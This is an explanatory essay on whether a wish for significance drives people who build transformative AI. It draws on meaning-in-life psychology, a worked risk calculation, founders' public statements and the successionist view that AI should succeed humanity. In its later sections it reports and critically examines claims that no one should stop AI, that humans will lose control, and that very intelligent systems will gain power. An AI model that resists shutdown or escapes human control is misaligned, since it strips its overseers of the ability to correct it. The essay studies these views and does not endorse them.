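# The Search for Significance as a Motive for Building Transformative AI

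## What a significance motive is and how it can affect beliefs about risk

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it is both the most important work there is and one of the most dangerous things anyone has attempted. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, called a successful transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". He noted that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, but said that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and calls building it too fast "reckless".

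A significance motive is the wish to matter by taking part in something of great and lasting importance. It is one proposed explanation for why someone who takes the danger of transformative AI seriously would go on building it. Simpler competing explanations include money, rivalry between companies, and a sober judgement that the benefits outweigh the danger.

A claim that work is important does not by itself show why someone does it. In his sentence, Altman ranks a project but does not say why he works on it, and his ranking may simply be correct if AI changes the world as much as he expects. Amodei gives a different reason for his twelve years in the field. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Wanting to cure disease is different from wanting to matter, although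 one person can easily have both motives.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever kind of system it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's definition is slightly stricter, requiring systems to be "generally smarter than humans". TIME magazine's examples of what such a system could do are managing a complex coding project from start to finish and writing a Pulitzer-worthy novel. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends. Many people could survive an existential catastrophe of the second kind, and a disaster that kills millions isn't necessarily existential.

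### Meaning in life and the quest for significance

Psychologists who study meaning focus on meaning *in* life, an experience that people can report, and leave the meaning *of* life to philosophers and theologians. *The Science of Meaning in Life* (King and Hicks, 2021), a review of the field, divides that experience into coherence, purpose and mattering.

Coherence is the sense that one's life and surroundings make sense. Even trivial things can affect it. In one experiment that King and Hicks describe, people who saw photographs of trees in seasonal order reported more meaning in life than people who saw less orderly material. Purpose is the sense that valued goals guide one's actions. People who report more purpose tend to live longer and to develop a range of health problems at a later age. Mattering is the belief that one's existence has a lasting effect on the world. Questionnaires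 measure it with statements such as "Whether my life ever existed matters even in the grand scheme of the universe".

Mattering is closest to what people have in mind when they suspect AI builders of seeking significance, and some evidence suggests that it is especially important to a sense of meaning in life. *Meaning Is About Mattering* (Costin and Vignoles, 2020), a preregistered study, surveyed 442 people twice, a month apart. Those who scored higher on mattering in the first survey tended to judge their lives more meaningful in the second, even after adjustment for earlier scores on meaning, purpose and coherence. Purpose and coherence did not predict later meaning in this way. The effect of mattering was modest, with one standard deviation more mattering predicting about a fifth of a standard deviation more meaning (standardised coefficient 0.21), and it held for both religious and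 non-religious participants.

The ranking is too uncertain to build much on. Costin and Vignoles warn that questionnaires may favour mattering, because people arrive at a sense of mattering through deliberate reflection, and that a different time lag might have changed the result. King and Hicks note that other studies suggest coherence, purpose and mattering contribute equally to a sense of meaning.

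People can also feel that they matter because they are important to others. *Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life* (2025) describes an experiment in which increasing people's feeling of being important to others also increased their sense of meaning. The paper concludes that mattering to other people contributes at least as much to meaning as mattering to the universe. An engineer who talks about the fate of the species may therefore get most of her sense of meaning from her colleagues.

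Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, define the quest for significance as the desire to matter, to have dignity and to merit respect. They hold that everyone has this need, though in different strengths, and that it drives behaviour only when something activates it. The trigger can be a loss of significance, such as failure, humiliation or rejection, or the prospect of a gain, such as the chance to do something heroic. The person's response depends on a shared narrative about which actions earn respect, and on a network of people who uphold that narrative and reward those who live up to it.

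Experiments support both triggers. American students who were asked to recall being humiliated endorsed their existing political position more strongly, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. In a second experiment, people who wrote a short paragraph about a personal hero then reported a stronger desire for significance than a control group did.

The theory could plausibly apply to an AI laboratory whose members believe they are making history, since they have a narrative, a network and a very large prospective gain. But this is an extrapolation. Much of the evidence that Kruglanski and colleagues cite is correlational and concerns political violence, including studies of detained militants in Sri Lanka and the Philippines. The two experiments above measured political commitment and a wish for respect, and neither measured how people estimate danger.

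### Four routes from the motive to conduct

Suppose an engineer, Ruth, has a job offer from a company that is trying to build superintelligence. She has read what she can and thinks there is a 10% chance that the project ends in an existential catastrophe. Her evidence supports that estimate. She will join only if she thinks the project as a whole is worth doing.

Her decision can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *B* the value she places on success and *C* the loss if it goes wrong, with both values measured against a world in which nobody builds the system. She should favour the project if

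(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*.

Ruth sets the loss at 100 points and success at 10. The expected gain is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the expected loss 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she turns the offer down. With those values she would accept only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 9.1%. The figures are invented, and engineers seldom write this down, but they show where a wish to matter could enter the calculation.

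The wish may lead to **discounting**, a lower estimate of the risk *p*. Ruth would love to join, so she reads the reassuring papers less critically than the alarming ones, and after some weeks she puts the risk at 5%, though no new evidence justifies the change. The expected gain is now 9.5 and the expected loss 5, and she joins. She started so close to the threshold that a drop from 10% to 9% would have been enough. Experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one wants, bear on how likely this is. King and Hicks also suggest that people may cling even to worldviews that serve them badly because those worldviews give their lives meaning. A network could add to the effect, since Kruglanski and colleagues describe groups as tending to reject members who stray from the consensus.

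In **knowing acceptance**, the wish raises *B* and leaves *p* unchanged. Ruth still says the risk is 10% and believes it, but success now looks twice as valuable to her, 20 points instead of 10. Her expected gain is therefore 18, against an expected loss of 10. She joins knowing this, and would join at any risk up to about 16.7%. A speaker at an OpenAI forum event talked about the goal in a similar way, saying that once you see that everyone's basic material needs might be met, you think it is "actually really worth it". This remark is about the size of the benefit, and we can't infer from it how much risk the speaker would accept.

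Ruth's extra ten points may represent a larger benefit to humanity, as she now sees it, or what she personally gains from having been there when it happened. The arithmetic is the same either way, but in the second case everyone else runs the 10% risk while only Ruth receives the additional reward. In his 2023 statement, Altman described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside". If both *B* and *C* really were infinite, the inequality would give no answer at any probability between zero and one.

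The wish for significance may shape the field through **selection**, by affecting who joins it, without changing anyone's mind. Imagine that Ruth has wanted to do something historic since school, and so has always valued success at 20 points. She applies to the company, while a classmate with the same skills and the same 10% estimate but no such ambition goes to write software for hospitals. A survey of the company's staff would then find many people who long for significance, even though their work did not cause that longing and it did not affect their estimates.

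Selection can also make it look as though people have discounted a risk when they haven't. Suppose Ruth and four other graduates estimate the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 13% and 20%, an average of 10%. If the two most worried don't join the company, the average among those who do is just under 6%. An outsider who compared the company's engineers with the graduating class might conclude that the engineers had talked themselves into optimism, even though none of them had changed their estimate.

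**Justification afterwards.** In the last version, Ruth takes the job because it pays three times her present salary and a friend already works there. She does not do the sum. A year later, a relative asks how she can work on something that she herself gives a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and she answers that it is the most important project in history. She may be sincere, but the thought played no part in her decision. Without it, she would have taken the same job and given a different answer. However, a reason repeated often enough can become a real one, and this one may keep her there when a competitor offers more.

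These routes will often overlap in one person's career. Someone may enter the field because the work seems momentous, come to value success more highly once inside, and also underestimate the risk a little. The routes are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. Better evidence about danger could help an engineer who underestimates it, but it would do little for one who already estimates it accurately and has decided that success is worth the risk.

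### When a motive counts against a belief

People who suspect a significance motive often want to conclude that the builder's confidence deserves less trust. This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less confidence because its cause has no connection with its truth. Suppose Ruth's wish to matter lowered her risk estimate from 10% to 5%, and would have done so however dangerous the project was. Then her new estimate is not evidence about the project's risk, and she should go back to her evidence. The true risk could still happen to be 5% or lower.

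A significance motive explains a belief about risk only if the person holds the belief because of the motive. Ruth may want to matter and also come across a sound technical result that lowers her estimate of the risk from 10% to 5%. She has the motive, but it didn't produce her new estimate, and pointing to it doesn't rebut the result.

It is also fairly easy to show that a significance motive is present. If Kruglanski and colleagues are right that the need for significance is universal, AI builders have it too. Very little is needed to engage it. *Moved by the Lightest Touch of Meaning* reports four studies in which adults and children as young as four strongly preferred making art that would be saved over making art that would not last. A critic who shows that an AI researcher wants her work to count has therefore shown something that is true of most people, including young children.

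The causal claim is harder to establish. *The Quest for Significance*, by Kruglanski and the journalist Dan Raviv, argues that the desire for meaning draws some people towards conspiracy theories, according to the publisher's announcement of the book, Taylor & Francis' *People Turn to Conspiracy Theories in a Subconscious Quest*. That desire could draw people in whether or not there was a conspiracy, and a debunking argument needs a cause that works independently of the truth in this way. But a tendency in some people does not establish how a particular person came to a particular belief.

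The argument applies most directly to discounting, where the motive distorts a belief about a fact. It has little force against knowing acceptance, because Ruth's estimate is still the one her evidence supports. A critic would have to object to her values or to her right to risk other people's lives. With selection, each engineer's estimate may be well founded, even though the company's average is a poor guide to what informed people in general think.

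People who expect disaster from AI face similar suspicions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains about people who think about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", while granting that many others have approached them soberly. This is a criticism of how some people think and talk. To debunk their beliefs, it would also need evidence that something other than the facts produced them.

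Does the wish to matter lead AI builders to underestimate the danger, do they see the danger and accept it, or do money and rivalry explain more of what they do? And if optimists deserve less trust when their belief gives their lives meaning, does that apply equally to people who expect catastrophe?

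## How founders and researchers describe what they are building

The most easily found evidence of a significance motive is what builders say about their work. A few talk about making a god, and others call their work the most important in history. Critics often quote such remarks as conclusive proof of the motive, but the speaker may have been answering a question about something else, such as copyright or fundraising.

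### Reading a public statement as evidence of motive

A statement is evidence of a motive only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it without that motive. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive has a strong wish to matter, and the executive then tells a newspaper that his company is doing historic work. Perhaps 90% of executives with that wish would say this, but so would 75% of those without it, because the claim also attracts customers and investors. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the observer should move from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%.

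Suppose the observer instead finds a diary entry in which the executive hopes people will remember him for centuries. If 30% of executives with the wish would write that, and only 5% of those without it, the same calculation gives about an 86% chance that he has the wish. The diary entry is far more informative than the newspaper remark because executives with the wish are six times as likely as those without it to write the entry, but only 1.2 times as likely to make the remark.

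Founders and researchers make several kinds of statements, which are evidence of different things. A sincere forecast that machines will far surpass us shows what the speaker expects, but he may dread that outcome or want it for the profits. A joke shows that an idea is familiar, but little about whether anyone believes it. A recruiting pitch shows what the speaker thinks will attract the listener, so it may be better evidence about the people who accept than about the speaker. A private record is usually the best evidence of motive because the writer has no public to win over, though people also joke and boast in private.

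According to *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile in The Atlantic, OpenAI's founders "wanted to summon a superintelligence into the world". The word "summon" suggests sorcery, but the reporter chose it, so it doesn't show how the founders themselves describe their work.

### God language

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, used the most overtly religious language. In 2015 he registered a church, Way of the Future, as a non-profit religious corporation in California. Its mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through worship of it. *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Revealer, recounts that the church reported no activities, income or spending until 2017. Levandowski drafted its bylaws that May, a day after Uber, then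 his employer, threatened to fire him for refusing to cooperate in a lawsuit over files taken from Google. The bylaws made him leader until he resigned or died.

"What is going to be created will effectively be a god," Levandowski told Wired in November 2017 (Harris, 2017). He meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god that causes hurricanes, and asked what else one would call it. This was a forecast, but he gave his reasons elsewhere in the interview. He insisted that his church was no joke, and said he had chosen a church over a company partly so that nobody could accuse him of doing it for money. He called raising a god a huge opportunity. He also expected a superior intelligence to take charge of the planet and wanted it to know who had helped, which sounds more like prudence than a wish to matter.

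Some of the people around Levandowski took the project less seriously. When Harris contacted the church's listed advisers, one was surprised to find himself named as its chief financial officer. Another, a friend from university, had thought the "church of robots" was a nerdy joke or a marketing ploy. Levandowski's own sincerity is hard to judge from a text he sent in September 2016 to Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive: "We’re going to take over the world…one robot at a time". It could have been ambition, banter between business partners, or both.

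Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, according to records described in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), and gave its remaining $175,172 to a civil rights legal fund. In November 2023 he announced its revival and claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. The Revealer later looked for them and found a 342-member Reddit group whose link to Levandowski was unclear. The episode is good evidence that one wealthy engineer was willing to publicly associate himself with an AI god, but not that many of his colleagues wanted one.

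In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that the technology world keeps reusing religious themes because people evolved these patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. He concedes that many who imagine godlike machines may not be serious. But Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon theologian he interviewed, means it literally and regards the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological "singularity" as the same thing. Cannon's company, however, sells health supplements rather than AI. Epstein's explanation also rests largely on fear of death, and a person can fear death without wanting to do anything historic.

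Altman's best-known phrase of this kind, "magic intelligence in the sky", comes from a November 2023 interview with the Financial Times, reproduced in Today in the Markets' *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'*. He used it to describe OpenAI's "one single product". He complained that people saw the company as a collection of things such as ChatGPT, a software interface and a partnership with Microsoft, which he considered only channels for that product. In the same interview he said he hoped to raise much more money from Microsoft. The phrase describes OpenAI's product in grand terms that would suit a company seeking billions of dollars, and Altman did not offer it as his reason for working there.

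At the DealBook Summit the same month, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin pressed Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, about copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Techdirt's *Elon Says Copyright/AI Lawsuits Don’t Matter Because ‘Digital God’ Will Arrive* reports that Musk replied "by the time these lawsuits are decided we’ll have Digital God", and said Sorkin could ask it. This is also a forecast, and it let Musk avoid an awkward legal question. If he meant it, he expected an extraordinarily capable system within the few years that a court case takes. That timing deserves some caution, because he later described himself in the interview as "naturally optimistic about time scales" (Rev, 2023). The remark shows that Musk was willing to call a superintelligence a god, but he gave no reason in it for wanting to build one.

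In 2026 Musk returned to the theme on God Coded, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) quotes him comparing Tesla's humanoid robots with humans, who he thought might well have been made in God's image. "To Optimus, we are the gods," he said. The comparison makes the builder a god, which is a more flattering role than the machine's servant. But when the host asked about people idolising AI, Musk replied that "people will worship practically anything". He also retold an old joke in which researchers ask a series of ever smarter machines whether there is a god, until one answers that there is now. The joke shows that the idea has been around in the field for a long time, though people can find it funny without wanting such a machine.

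The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a company party and burned a wooden effigy at a gathering of the leadership. These rituals are harder to attribute to marketing, because he performed them among colleagues, without customers or investors to impress. They fit Kruglanski's picture of a group that shares a narrative and rewards people for living up to it. But the effigy represented an AI that did not follow human intentions, so burning it dramatised a duty to prevent harm. Someone who finds great meaning in that duty might become more alert to danger.

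### The greatest project and the most important job

Altman made his strongest claim for his own role in a May 2025 Financial Times interview, republished in the Irish Times as *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025), where he said he has the "coolest, most important job maybe in history". In 2023 he had ranked the importance of a project, the transition to superintelligence, but here he ranks his own position and shows some delight in it. This is modest evidence that he enjoys feeling important, but it doesn't show that the feeling made him take the job or keeps him in it. He also describes himself in the article as OpenAI's "marketing division", and a chief executive who markets his company has good reason to call its work historic whatever he feels.

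Altman came closer to stating a motive when he spoke to students at Harvard. According to Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard*, he was drawn to AI as a student some twenty years earlier because it seemed that it would be the coolest, most important and most exciting thing if it worked. "I really like things that, if they work, really matter," he said, even if their chance of working isn't very high. Importance was part of why he chose the field, but as with Amodei's wish to cure disease, he may have cared about the importance of the work and not about his own part in it.

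Founders can also remember their careers as more orderly than they were. In July 2025 Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that people always "find a way to put ourselves at the center of the story" (Fortune, 2025). He was reassuring listeners about life alongside very capable AI, but if he is right about people in general, founders are likely to do the same when they look back on their early choices.

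Some of Altman's other remarks leave his motives less clear. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), he said "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company run by an AI chief executive, and asked how he could speed that up. Someone who valued the job for its importance might be less eager to give it up, although being remembered as the first to hand it to an AI would also be a distinction. In the same conversation, he predicted that scientific work, such as curing diseases and achieving nuclear fusion, would be both the most important thing OpenAI does and the most profitable. If he is right, we can't tell from his decision to pursue that work whether he cares more about importance or profit.

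OpenAI's early recruiting pitch is evidence about the researchers who joined as well as about Altman. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), the interviewer asked how OpenAI had hired so many leading researchers in its early days, often for much less money than its competitors offered. "The pitch was just come build AGI," Altman answered. He explained that saying this openly was close to heresy at the time, so it would "filter out 99% of the world" and leave only talented, original thinkers. He added that building yet another photo-sharing app would not attract people in the same way.

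The pitch is weak evidence of what Altman wanted, because recruiters use whatever works. The recruits' willingness to accept less pay is stronger evidence of what they wanted. It suggests that the early company probably attracted people who cared unusually strongly about building AGI, but it doesn't show why they cared. Curiosity, brilliant colleagues or a hope of making AI safe could each have been worth a pay cut. Altman credits the pitch with finding original people and doesn't mention a hunger for meaning. He also gave this account years later, and it flatters both him and the people he hired. By 2025 his test for recruits was more practical. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he asks how candidates use AI today, and takes it as a good sign if they have thought seriously about what their working day will look like in three years.

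Musk's grandest claims in 2026 are about humanity's task, with AI as one part of it. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), he told God Coded that one of our main tasks is to spread consciousness beyond Earth. But he gave a more defensive reason for founding OpenAI, saying he wanted a counterweight to Google after quarrelling with its co-founder Larry Page over whether humanity should outlast more advanced machines. Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială* reports a similar argument in his speech to staff at Cursor, a coding company he had recently bought. He told them that people would eventually be unable to control AI, so his company had to build technology that could control it before its rivals did. The speech was less public than a podcast, but it was still a kind of recruiting pitch to new employees.

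Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has described his aim the way a company would announce a product. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as looking forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world". Meta planned at the time to invest $115 to $135 billion in a single year, but he made no claim in that remark about his own place in history.

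### Builders who reject or avoid the language

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve, Amodei criticises public figures who warn about AI, as well as AI company leaders, for talking like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it is dangerous to treat practical technological goals in religious terms. Yet the cures he expects from AI would be among the greatest achievements in history. Someone who rejects the role of prophet can still find immense meaning in the work, so the absence of religious language is weak evidence that a person is not motivated by significance.

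Someone can describe the goal of AGI in grand terms and still doubt that the current method will reach it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* lists Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, among the researchers who believed that simply enlarging language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not produce AGI. Altman also said that language alone would not be enough, in the same interview in which he talked of magic intelligence.

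Altman uses plainer language when it suits the audience. At the TED conference in 2025, he suggested that workers worried about their jobs could think of AI as "this new tool" that would let them do more, as earlier technologies had (transcript from The Singju Post, 2025). In September 2026, he was promoting OpenAI's latest model to would-be entrepreneurs as a supply of "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. Altman may sincerely believe both of these descriptions as well as the one he gave to a newspaper that investors read, which presented AI as magic. But a critic who quotes only the newspaper description has picked the one that best fits the theory.

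### What little is known about other staff

Almost all of these speakers are founders or chief executives, who are unusual people and have unusual reasons to talk. The evidence about the thousands of engineers and researchers who work for them is mostly anecdotal, and several of the anecdotes come from their employers. Altman said in 2023 that his employees often lose sleep over AIs they might one day release without fully understanding the dangers (Andersen, 2023, *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*). This would suggest that they take the risk seriously, but it also makes the company look good.

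Employees occasionally give their own reasons. Kyle Kosic left OpenAI for Musk's new company xAI in 2023, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he was excited about xAI because "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". His reason concerned power and competition, and he gave it publicly as one of 12 people at his new employer.

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and he was back within days. Their motives are hard to infer from the letter alone. They may have been defending a mission that gave their lives meaning, but they may equally have been loyal to Altman, angry at the board or worried about the value of their shares.

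## The view that AI should be humanity's heir

Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and some of them would accept human extinction as part of that change. Most lab leaders who call AI a god or the greatest project in history also promise that people will be there to enjoy the results. Successionists either don't make that promise or treat it as optional. Successionism is decades older than ChatGPT, and one of its best-known defenders has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

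### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that robots would match human intelligence within a few decades and then surpass it. He called these machines the children of our minds. He expected people to live off the machines' work for a time, but thought the machines would eventually seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away".

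Thinking of AIs as humanity's children makes their replacing us seem like inheritance. A daughter who moves into your house after your death hasn't robbed you, as a stranger who took it over would have. The machines Moravec imagined would inherit our language, science and stories, but not our genes. He thought that human development already happened mostly through culture, so that heirs who carried on the culture would continue the human line.

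A successionist can argue this way without contempt for people. On this view, a being's moral importance depends on what it can experience and achieve, whatever it is made of, and machines may one day experience and achieve far more than we can. Humanity will eventually evolve into something else or die out anyway. Parents already accept that other people will take their place, and most hope that those people will have better lives. A successionist would conclude that if our heirs could flourish for billions of years, that would be better than a future in which we kept our position and eventually died out without heirs.

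The comparison is weakest on the cause of the parents' death. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec's humans fade away because their children outcompete them. A species also has no natural lifespan that is about to run out. Moravec nevertheless drew a practical conclusion from the image in a later book, *Robot* (1999), where he urged people to give the machines every advantage and to bow out when they themselves could no longer contribute.

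Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, expected a much less peaceful succession. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them, and he thought it could kill billions. He sided mostly with the Cosmists. He was unusually direct about accepting the risk, writing that the prospect of building such creatures filled him with a religious awe that drove him on despite the horrors that might follow.

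### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Richard Sutton*, a four-part argument that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
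2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises and the conclusion, but they are less secure than his agreement suggests. Sutton is right that humanity has no common government, but countries that disagree about most things have still agreed to ban particular ones, such as chemical weapons. A lack of general consensus therefore doesn't prove that nobody could restrict superintelligence.

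Sutton's premise is that researchers will "eventually" understand intelligence, which could mean a long time from now. He thinks large language models are a dead end, so he can believe in succession without expecting it soon. If understanding intelligence takes another two hundred years, his argument has little bearing on what anyone should build this decade. His claim that researchers won't stop at human level also depends heavily on the claim that nobody can make them stop.

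His final premise leaves out the intelligent thing's goals. Humans dominate chimpanzees partly because we are cleverer, but also because we want land and food. A very intelligent system that did not want resources for itself, or that reliably deferred to people, would not necessarily end up in charge. Sutton could answer that if many rivals build many systems, at least one will seek power and outgrow the rest. That seems plausible, but the outcome then depends on how people design AI and how many compete to build it.

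Even if the argument succeeds, it only describes what will happen, and Sutton knows this. He told Patel that the possible futures include good and bad outcomes, and that he wanted to ask how we should feel about them. He then encouraged people to think positively, for two reasons that don't depend on inevitability. The first is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building one would be a great success for science and the humanities. The second is that, from "the point of view of the universe", it would be a major transition. Humans, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could be understood and changed at will, and could design others. Sutton counts this as the last of four great stages, after dust and stars, then planets, then life, and thinks we should be proud of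 bringing it about.

Sutton moves here from claiming that AI succession will happen to claiming that we should welcome it. This step needs a further premise, either that a universe with designed minds is better than one without them, or at least that those minds are ours. He doesn't claim to prove either. Whether we celebrate AIs as our offspring or recoil from them in horror feels to him like a choice, though he finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be one. If it is a choice, someone can accept every premise and still choose horror without making a mistake.

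Patel objected that calling AIs part of humanity would not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that attitudes to succession depend a lot on attitudes to change, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before backing them. He also doubted that we understand these systems, which undermines Sutton's contrast between minds that people merely copy and minds that they design. Engineers design the process that trains today's AI systems, but they can explain only some of what it produces.

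### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast about life after humanity, would welcome only what he calls a "worthy successor" as humanity's heir. This is a mind with so much more capability and moral value than all of humanity that we would prefer it to decide the future of life. He says it must be conscious, so that it can have experiences. It must also have autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system's ability to keep creating itself, by which he means that the successor would go on developing and discovering new kinds of value.

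He explained why at a symposium in New York in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel attended and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences of bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Anyone who accepts this image has already agreed to value people only for the consciousness they carry, whereas Moravec's similar image casts humanity as a parent, who matters for her own sake.

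### Four different claims

People who sound alike when they discuss AI succession may disagree about whether it is inevitable, permissible, desirable, or something people should work for. Even if succession is inevitable, none of the other claims follow, just as murder is wrong even though everyone dies. A person can also think a worthy successor would be wonderful but oppose building one because the attempt is too risky or the rest of humanity hasn't agreed to it.

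Larry Page, who co-founded Google, is the most powerful person reported to believe that succession is desirable. According to Vox, he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Much of the story comes from Musk, who has retold it for years as his reason for founding OpenAI. The physicist Max Tegmark gives an independent account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He watched the two men argue at a party and remembered Page defending digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013. Because the accounts disagree about the date, the exact words may be unreliable too, but they agree on which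 side each man took.

Musk's position has shifted. In August 2014, in a post that opens Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main operating system. He added that this role for humans was unfortunately becoming more probable, according to the Spanish translation in Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015). By early 2026 he was stating it as fact, and The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "are just" the bootloader. In October 2026 he went further and said that if superintelligence reached the stars, its bootloader would have achieved "a great success condition". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he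 continued to warn about AI's risks.

Other remarks by Musk suggest the same view. *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish report from Ekonomist, has him saying that nobody should press a button to stop AI even if one existed, and that humans may lose control of it entirely within ten years. He thought the most likely result was extraordinary abundance for everyone, so he was not predicting extinction there. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), discusses a long interview from earlier in the year and concludes that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But Mowshowitz also calls Musk an unreliable narrator who often says things he knows to be false. Musk is also promoting data centres in space, and talk of superintelligence among the stars makes that business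 sound more appealing.

| | Inevitable? | Permissible? | Desirable? | Should people work for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and then bow out |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Encourages pride in it | Says not to resist it |
| Page (as others report) | Calls it the next step in evolution | Yes | Yes | Would let digital minds be free |
| Faggella | Thinks humanity can't stay as it is | If the successor is worthy | If the successor is worthy | Yes, by defining and creating a worthy one |
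| Musk | Increasingly probable since 2014 | Apparently, by 2026 | Called it a success in October 2026 | Builds AI, but gives defensive reasons |

Sutton is the hardest to place in the last column. Obsolete quotes him as saying in an earlier year that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Not resisting succession is a weaker position than helping to bring it about. However, the notes to Faggella's podcast episode *Richard Sutton* list him as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a laboratory trying to build AGI.

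### How common the view is

Journalists have found successionists at dinners, parties and conferences, but their accounts don't include a count. The New York symposium was an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy, and that Faggella's speech drew loud applause. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential.

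An event for people interested in replacing humanity will attract people who like the idea, but this one also attracted others. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued in his speech that AI could be "just a tool for us". Some guests wanted to enhance or upload themselves rather than die out, and Samuel went as a critic. Even if a staff list showed that three AI companies had employees in the room, we could infer very little about what those employees believe, and even less about their colleagues' beliefs.

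Faggella had held a similar symposium in San Francisco a few months earlier, which Wired covered. Later in 2025, David A. Price wrote an essay for the Wall Street Journal about "cheerful apocalyptics" in technology. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* summarises it and names Sutton as their distinguished advocate. Price had previously sorted AI researchers into optimists, who think they can make AI serve human interests, and pessimists, who want to stop before it kills everyone. He was surprised to meet people who asked what the big deal was. His essay shows that such people exist, but nearly every report on the subject, including this one, mentions Sutton, so the articles may offer fewer independent examples than their number suggests.

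Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, formed a different impression from a similar position. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that successionism doesn't seem popular or common, although she had overheard people say that humans could all disappear if something better replaced them. She did find a milder idea alarmingly common.

### Handover and the November 2026 debate

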